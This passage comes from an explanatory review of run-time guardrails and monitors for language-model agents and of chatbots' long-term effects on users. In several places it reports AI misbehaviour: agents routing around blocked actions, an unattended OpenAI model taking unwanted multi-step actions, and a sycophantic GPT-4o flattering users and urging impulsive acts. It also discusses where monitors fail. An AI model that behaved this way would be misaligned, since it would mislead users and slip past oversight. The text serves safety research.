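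ReGuard lets the nominal agent's proposed action pass if Q is positive. Otherwise, it substitutes its own recovery action, chosen for its high Q. If the action is a whole sentence, ReGuard adds its safety values to the base model's scores for each next word fragment, so that the text stays fluent. Refusing to act would not work in the driving case, because the car would still hit the obstacle if it did not steer towards safety.

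### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving experiment, a simulated car moved at constant speed among obstacles, and a text described its surroundings. At each step the controller could steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy steer the whole way:

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon training with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
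| One-step training, with labels from the policy above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so its result says little about what stronger models could do with more time to think.

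The results for the two policies trained one action at a time bear on the dispute about MONA. This training worked slightly better than ReGuard when the feedback came from a source that knew the long-run consequences, but far worse when a language model had to guess them. The quality of the forecast mattered more than how many steps the training covered.

In a second test, Llama models of three sizes drove the car, and the guardrails intervened only when their monitors detected danger. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three models, although the researchers had trained it with only the smallest. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to predict whether the next step would end in failure. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, which isn't an option for a car at speed.

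The researchers then replaced the Llama Guard monitor's stop with a recovery policy. The success rate hardly improved, even with the one-step policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. Because the monitor looked only one step ahead, it triggered the recovery policy when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. A short-horizon action can be good enough if it comes in time, but the decision to intervene has to look further ahead.

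ReGuard's own monitor also approved 44% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed to keep the car safe, along with 99% of those after which the policy succeeded. According to Pandya and colleagues, the learned value is close to what an ideal recovery policy would achieve, but ReGuard's actual policy does worse. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem allows a poor recovery policy, provided that the monitor accurately predicts how well that policy will do, which ReGuard's monitor does not do.

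The shopping experiment is much weaker evidence. Pandya and colleagues tested eight carts, and ReGuard kept seven of them within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without extra training, and three smaller Llama models each kept four or five within budget. ReGuard's lead of two or three carts over the Llama models could easily be due to chance.

In a third experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. The researchers told ReGuard which way the driver should steer, so the test measured only whether it could get the driver to comply. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. For this driver, ReGuard had learned to emphasise the danger and put the direction in capital letters.

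ReGuard gave this urgent advice at 72% of time steps. A person who received so many warnings would probably start to ignore them, but the simulated driver could not because it followed fixed instructions.

### Forecasting from an agent's habits

ReGuard estimates what the best recovery could achieve. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe if it keeps behaving as it usually does.

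An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then records runs and counts how often the robot moves from one state to another. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability of that transition is 17%. To avoid treating rare events as impossible, the method can add 1 to the count of every transition that could physically happen.

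The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. It is equally likely to finish cooking, which ends the danger, or to leave the room. Once outside, it has an 80% chance of returning in time and a 20% chance of staying away too long. If p is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and q is the probability from outside, then

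p = 0.5 + 0.5q and q = 0.8p

The solution is p = 0.83 and q = 0.67. While the robot is in the kitchen, the next step can't cause a violation, but there is a 17% chance of one later. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the robot left the room. ProbGuard can calculate these probabilities in advance, so it only has to look up the current state at run time.

The example works because the cooking can end safely. If the robot could reach the unsafe state from every other state, the chain's probability of staying safe forever would be zero, and every state would set off the alarm. For such systems, ProbGuard has to use a limited time window.

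Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the method needs between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs, for the properties they monitor, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. They used only 30 per scenario, to test whether the method is useful with little data. A standard formula for the error with n runs, √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n), gives 0.1 for 185 runs and 0.25 for 30. With 30 runs, the true probability of safety could therefore be 0.45 when the predicted one is 0.7.

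More runs would reduce this sampling error but wouldn't correct a poor choice of facts. In the GHOST tests from the last section, whether a deletion was safe depended on a rule from many messages earlier. A Markov chain can't account for such a rule unless the expert includes it in the state.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the warnings on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios the car went on to break a traffic law or crash. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven, but the warning times and false alarms depended heavily on the threshold:

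| Intervene if the probability of staying safe is below | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning therefore came from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms could not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warning times were shorter than a second. One was 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for each check.

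The researchers also tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Here they compared stopping the agent with adding a warning to its prompt that named the rule at risk and the reason for the alarm:

| Response when the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
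| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevented most of the harm because it kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent instead preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds. But this version doesn't enforce anything, since the agent could ignore the warning.

Blocking single actions can have the same drawback. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty. It also concludes that the guarantees of run-time monitoring cover only single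 steps or short horizons.

### Harm without a single moment of failure

A collision or an overspent budget is easy to define. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) considers less clear-cut failures in education, therapy and care, where an interaction can go wrong gradually. For example, an AI tutor may start with explanations at the right level and gradually make them too advanced. A mental-health chatbot instructed to recommend professional help may do so when a user states a risk openly, but miss signs that build up over several messages.

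The Grounded Observer system uses one model to propose a response and another, the observer, to check it against a set of constraints. The check covers the course of the interaction as well as the latest message. The observer can accept the response, trigger a new one or redirect the conversation. Designers can change the constraints without retraining the first model.

Ramnauth and colleagues applied the system to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming difficult behaviour in schools, and report that it reduced drift in all three settings. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the system can't determine a person's state with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into exact conditions.

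Some gradual harms can be defined exactly if the state includes a running total. Suppose a school decides that an AI tutor may give away the full solution to at most three problems in each set of ten. No single solution breaks this rule, but a filter that keeps count can recognise the fourth and replace it with a hint, without planning ahead. This method is harder to apply to a rule such as "don't discourage the student", because there is nothing so simple to count.

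OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company moved from checking single actions to monitoring whole sequences. OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to a model that can work unattended for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't revealed. In some cases each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring limited use.

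It created new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions as it develops and can pause the session so the user can examine what happened and decide whether the model may continue. Pausing is a convenient fallback for software because most tasks can wait, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could still do damage.

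To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low in severity. In its post of 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

This is useful evidence that such monitoring is practical, but it doesn't establish how well the monitoring works. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations. The situations also came from known incidents, so they don't test how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt users less often. The company says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but the ProbGuard results show how much the choice of threshold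 can matter.

### Which guarantees survive

The reasoning behind safety filters applies to conversations as well as cars, and Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem holds no matter which agent proposes the actions. But the theorem requires that the interaction start in a safe state, that the monitor be accurate, and that the person's behavior stay within the assumed bounds. Although engineers can often verify these conditions for a machine, nobody has yet done so for a language-model agent.

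The safety value for the car in the first section follows from the laws of motion, but ReGuard estimates its value with a neural network. No theorem limits the error of that estimate in situations unlike those in ReGuard's simulator. Many tasks also lack a simulator that can reliably detect harm, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge. ReGuard also uses one fixed definition of safety, so it may need retraining when users have different requirements.

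Bajcsy and Fisac, like Pandya and colleagues, average the safety value over what the system might observe next, so even an exact solution to their equations doesn't guarantee safety in every run. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with value +10 or one with value −5. The average is +2.5, so the filter allows the action, even though half the time it leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A strict worst-case filter would use −5 and block the action.

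Missing information causes a similar problem. If the text describing a road doesn't mention a cyclist behind a parked van, the same internal state fits both a road with the cyclist and one without. A robust filter would have to be safe in both cases. Pandya and colleagues note this but, for simplicity, treat each internal state as a single estimate of the world. A robust filter would intervene more often, because almost any description leaves something out.

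ProbGuard's probabilities are calibrated on recorded runs of a particular agent, so they may be wrong as soon as the developer updates the model. ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and the agent received no warnings in the recorded runs. The value ReGuard calculates depends on what a recovery could achieve from the current state, so it can remain valid when a different agent proposes the actions. This is consistent with ReGuard's success with three Llama models.

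But either method can fail if the user's behavior changes. Suppose a shopping agent's designers assume that the user reads every order before confirming it and would catch an expensive mistake. After fifty correct orders, she stops reading them. The filter is still based on that assumption, so it now classifies some expensive mistakes as safe. A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because the forecast would still include the check she no longer makes.

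## Chatbots and their users over weeks and months

A chatbot could gradually make someone lonelier or less able to manage without help, even if every conversation looks fine. The shopper who stopped checking her orders would see an expensive mistake on her bill, but there may be no such record of these harms. Developers have mostly judged chatbots by what users think of single replies. An update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how this can go wrong.

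### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put too much weight on pleasing users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes combined in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

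Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Two days after the release, it could see this was a mistake, and on 28 April it began to restore the old version.

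The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on it.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the problem was visible within days, and OpenAI published no measurements of what happened to users afterwards. The episode shows that users' immediate approval can be a poor guide to a model's behavior, but measuring a chatbot's effects on people over weeks requires following the same people for that long.

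### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

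By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised very slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so these changes could have had other causes, such as the time of year.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and depended on it more emotionally (0.10). But participants chose how long to talk, and people whose social lives were getting worse may have talked more.

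In an analysis that held daily use constant, the voice groups did slightly better than the text group on loneliness and dependence. But the voices also led people to talk for longer (about 6 minutes a day with the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text), and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Holding use constant may therefore make the voices look better than they would in a direct comparison of the groups.

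Emotional dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence after four weeks, with a coefficient of 0.76. This could help a company identify users who are likely to become dependent, but it doesn't show that early measures can predict a chatbot's effect on people. People's initial loneliness, which the chatbot can't have caused, predicted their loneliness after the trial even more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.88.

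### Appeal fades while attachment grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects its users. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of five versions of a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the versions more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

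Some differences between the groups shrank over the month, while others grew. All of these are in points on a 100-point scale:

| Difference between groups | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging people found warm models than cold ones | 11 | 4 |
| How much more people relied on the model after emotional than political conversations | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| How much more comfortable they were sharing personal information in emotional conversations | 4.2 | 9.3 |

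A test that ended after a few days would therefore have overestimated how much people like warm models and underestimated how much they come to rely on a model they confide in. But after a week, people with warm models already saw the model as more of a friend and less of a tool, and this difference stayed about the same.

People who used warm models also felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. This sadness rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with warm models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the end of the study may partly explain it.

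Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became more attached to the model while liking it less, which they see as a possible sign of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between models is better but still modest evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one (one-sided p = 0.025).

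Warmth made no detectable difference to mental health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals are good evidence that warm and cold models have similar effects over a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

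These results don't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, so Kirk and colleagues also compared their participants with 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once. Daily emotional conversations made no difference, while daily political conversations were associated with better emotional health. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

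### Good ratings and less satisfying friendships

A 2026 trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, comes closest to testing what might have happened if OpenAI had kept its update. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

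People consistently rated the sycophantic version as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after using it. But its users were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. That shift appeared early and lasted throughout the trial, so measuring it early would have been informative. Ratings of single conversations would have been misleading, because they favoured the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

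Many other results were null. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one didn't significantly change people's emotional well-being, how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

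### Taking chatbots away, and giving people a better one

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effect by having people stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028) and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

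Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. These differences had not been significant when the break ended, so a study that stopped then would have missed them.

This is the only one of these trials that tested whether changes in the first week could explain a later effect. Satisfaction with social life after one week accounted for a reduction in loneliness of 0.054, about half of the overall effect, and extra time socialising accounted for 0.025. These estimates are exploratory. They also depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both the first-week changes and later loneliness, but a person who has a good week may both see more friends and feel less lonely later.

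The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so an estimate of 0.10 is uncertain.

Some chatbots measurably help their users. In a six-week trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people who used Flourish, an AI app designed to improve well-being, felt more positive emotion than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. The four-week result showed the benefit but understated its size at six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, though faster in the group with the app. Because loneliness can fall without the app, the drop in the MIT and OpenAI trial is hard to interpret.

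People can also benefit from a chatbot but benefit more from a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion, but the participants paired with a person had first met them briefly face to face, which may have helped.

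Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, about a year apart. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and because participants chose for themselves whether to use the service, unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it.

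### When an early measure can replace a late one

Developers can't wait six months before every update, so they need early measures that predict late outcomes. Such a measure is called a *surrogate*. Suppose W is the version of the chatbot that a person uses, S is an early measure and Y is the late outcome. The usual condition for S to be a surrogate is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

In other words, once we know the early measure S, knowing which version the person used doesn't help us predict the outcome Y. The version affects Y only through changes that S captures. A strong correlation between S and Y doesn't guarantee this.

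For example, suppose that satisfaction and dependence after one week are scores from 0 to 10, and that well-being after six months is

well-being = 50 + 3 × satisfaction − 4 × dependence

Users of the current chatbot have an average satisfaction of 6 and an average dependence of 2, so their well-being is 50 + 18 − 8 = 60. A new version raises satisfaction to 7 and dependence to 4. Well-being then falls to 50 + 21 − 16 = 55.

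A company that measures only satisfaction would expect the opposite. If dependence has been about 2 at every level of satisfaction, then in the company's past data each extra point of satisfaction goes with 3 more points of well-being, so the company predicts a well-being of 63 for the new version. Satisfaction does improve well-being here, but it isn't a surrogate for it, because among people with a satisfaction of 7, users of the old version average 63 and users of the new version average 55.

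The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method called the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measures. The company first uses past data to learn how these measures together predict the late outcome. It then runs a short randomised trial and compares the predicted outcomes of the two groups. If the index included both satisfaction and dependence, the company would correctly predict 55.

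The combined measures must still meet the surrogate condition, and their relationship to the outcome must be the same in the trial as in the past data. Both can fail if the effects take time to develop. Suppose dependence on the new version is 2.5 after a week and later reaches 4, while in the past data it stayed at its first-week level. The index then predicts 50 + 21 − 10 = 61, a small improvement, but well-being will fall to 55. Reliance grew in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so this is a realistic concern.

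It's also hard to confirm that a measure meets the condition. In the sycophancy trial, people who used the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people. The narrower gap between the two accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but it was more than half of the estimated total, so the gap probably isn't a complete surrogate. The best check would be to run many long trials and see which early measures predicted their results. Only a few such trials exist so far, and they used different chatbots and measured different outcomes.

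### What two papers document and what they propose

The first section's two papers on longitudinal effects argue that developers should collect this kind of evidence and use it in training. Neither paper reports a new experiment.

Denton and colleagues review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, and include benefits. For example, practising a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident when they have the real one. But some of their warnings go beyond the evidence. They cite the MIT and OpenAI trial among their sources for long-term social withdrawal and severe separation distress. That trial lasted only four weeks and had no group without a chatbot. After the first week, average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

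They propose "long-horizon alignment", which would train chatbots for people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate satisfaction. They warn against following the example of recommender systems. The companies running those systems moved from counting clicks to longer-term measures, but they mostly chose measures such as whether users came back, which can also reward a service for hooking them.

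Mitchell and colleagues compare ways to gather the evidence. Randomised trials can show what causes a change, but they usually last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but companies hold most of them, and other events in users' lives make it harder to tell what caused a change. Simulated users are safe and cheap, but they become less realistic in long simulations and can't reveal kinds of harm that are absent from the simulator's training data.

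They suggest estimating users' psychological state from what they write, looking for points where it starts to change quickly, and using the results as a reward in training or as a trigger for safeguards. They have not tested these proposals, and they acknowledge that such estimates can be badly biased and that a person who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. If the estimates are used as a reward, a chatbot might also learn to make people write as if they were happy, much as the retrained chatbots in an earlier section learned to exploit flaws in their feedback.

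### What a controller would need to track

A controller could still choose one reply at a time, as long as its record of the user included the changes that matter. For the student in the first section, it could count requests for full solutions, as the AI tutor's filter does in the last section. It could also give her one problem a week without help and switch to hints when her score falls. That score is much closer than her satisfaction to what the exam will measure.

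The conversation record needs to include dates as well as messages. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten mentions of depressive thoughts can take up the same amount of text whether they come in one evening or over ten weeks. A model that estimates elapsed time from the length of its history could therefore miss the trend.

Loneliness is harder to track because a chatbot can't observe whether its user had dinner with friends. The trials measured it with questionnaires, and a company could ask users to fill in a short one every few weeks.

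Even with good measurements, it would be hard for a controller to identify the chatbot's effect on any one person. In the sycophancy trial, the effect on social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group only about 56% of the time. Many other things probably contribute to a fall in one person's satisfaction.

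Such effects are much easier to detect across many people than in one person. A simple trial with two groups of about 1,600 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could easily run trials of that size and use the results to choose between versions of a chatbot. Monitoring individuals makes more sense for clear signs of danger, such as repeated talk of suicide, or for skills that the chatbot can test directly.

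### Whose long-term interests?

Trials with volunteers also raise fewer privacy concerns than monitoring all users. A record of someone's loneliness, dependence and mental health would be very sensitive, and people tell chatbots a lot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and warm models raised that rating. The most attached users might therefore have the most revealing records.

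Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people for consent repeatedly, because a person who agrees in January may not foresee what she will discuss in June. They also recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves her device. A company can then estimate averages across many users without learning much about any one of them. This works well for comparing versions of a chatbot, but a controller on the company's servers couldn't rely on noisy data to decide how to treat one person. The controller would have to keep an accurate record on her device or ask her to share that record.

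The paternalism objection is that a company has no right to decide what is good for its users. Many people want a quick answer or some reassurance, and may be right to want it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. Denton and colleagues accept that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they don't want developers to replace users' preferences with one fixed idea of what is good.

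But a company can't avoid the choice by following users' immediate preferences, because the chatbot may change those preferences. After a month, people who had used warm models were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in future AI companionship than people who had used cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect. Training on what people want in the moment also puts that preference ahead of their other goals, such as passing an exam.

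One compromise is to let users set the long-term goal themselves. In September, the student could tell the chatbot that she wants to be able to do the problems alone by June, and ask it to give her hints instead of solutions. The controller would then enforce her own decision. But if she asks for full solutions again in March, the company has to decide whether she has changed her mind for good reasons or has become dependent. It could ask her to confirm the change the next day, which would leave the decision to her but make it harder to give up the goal on impulse.
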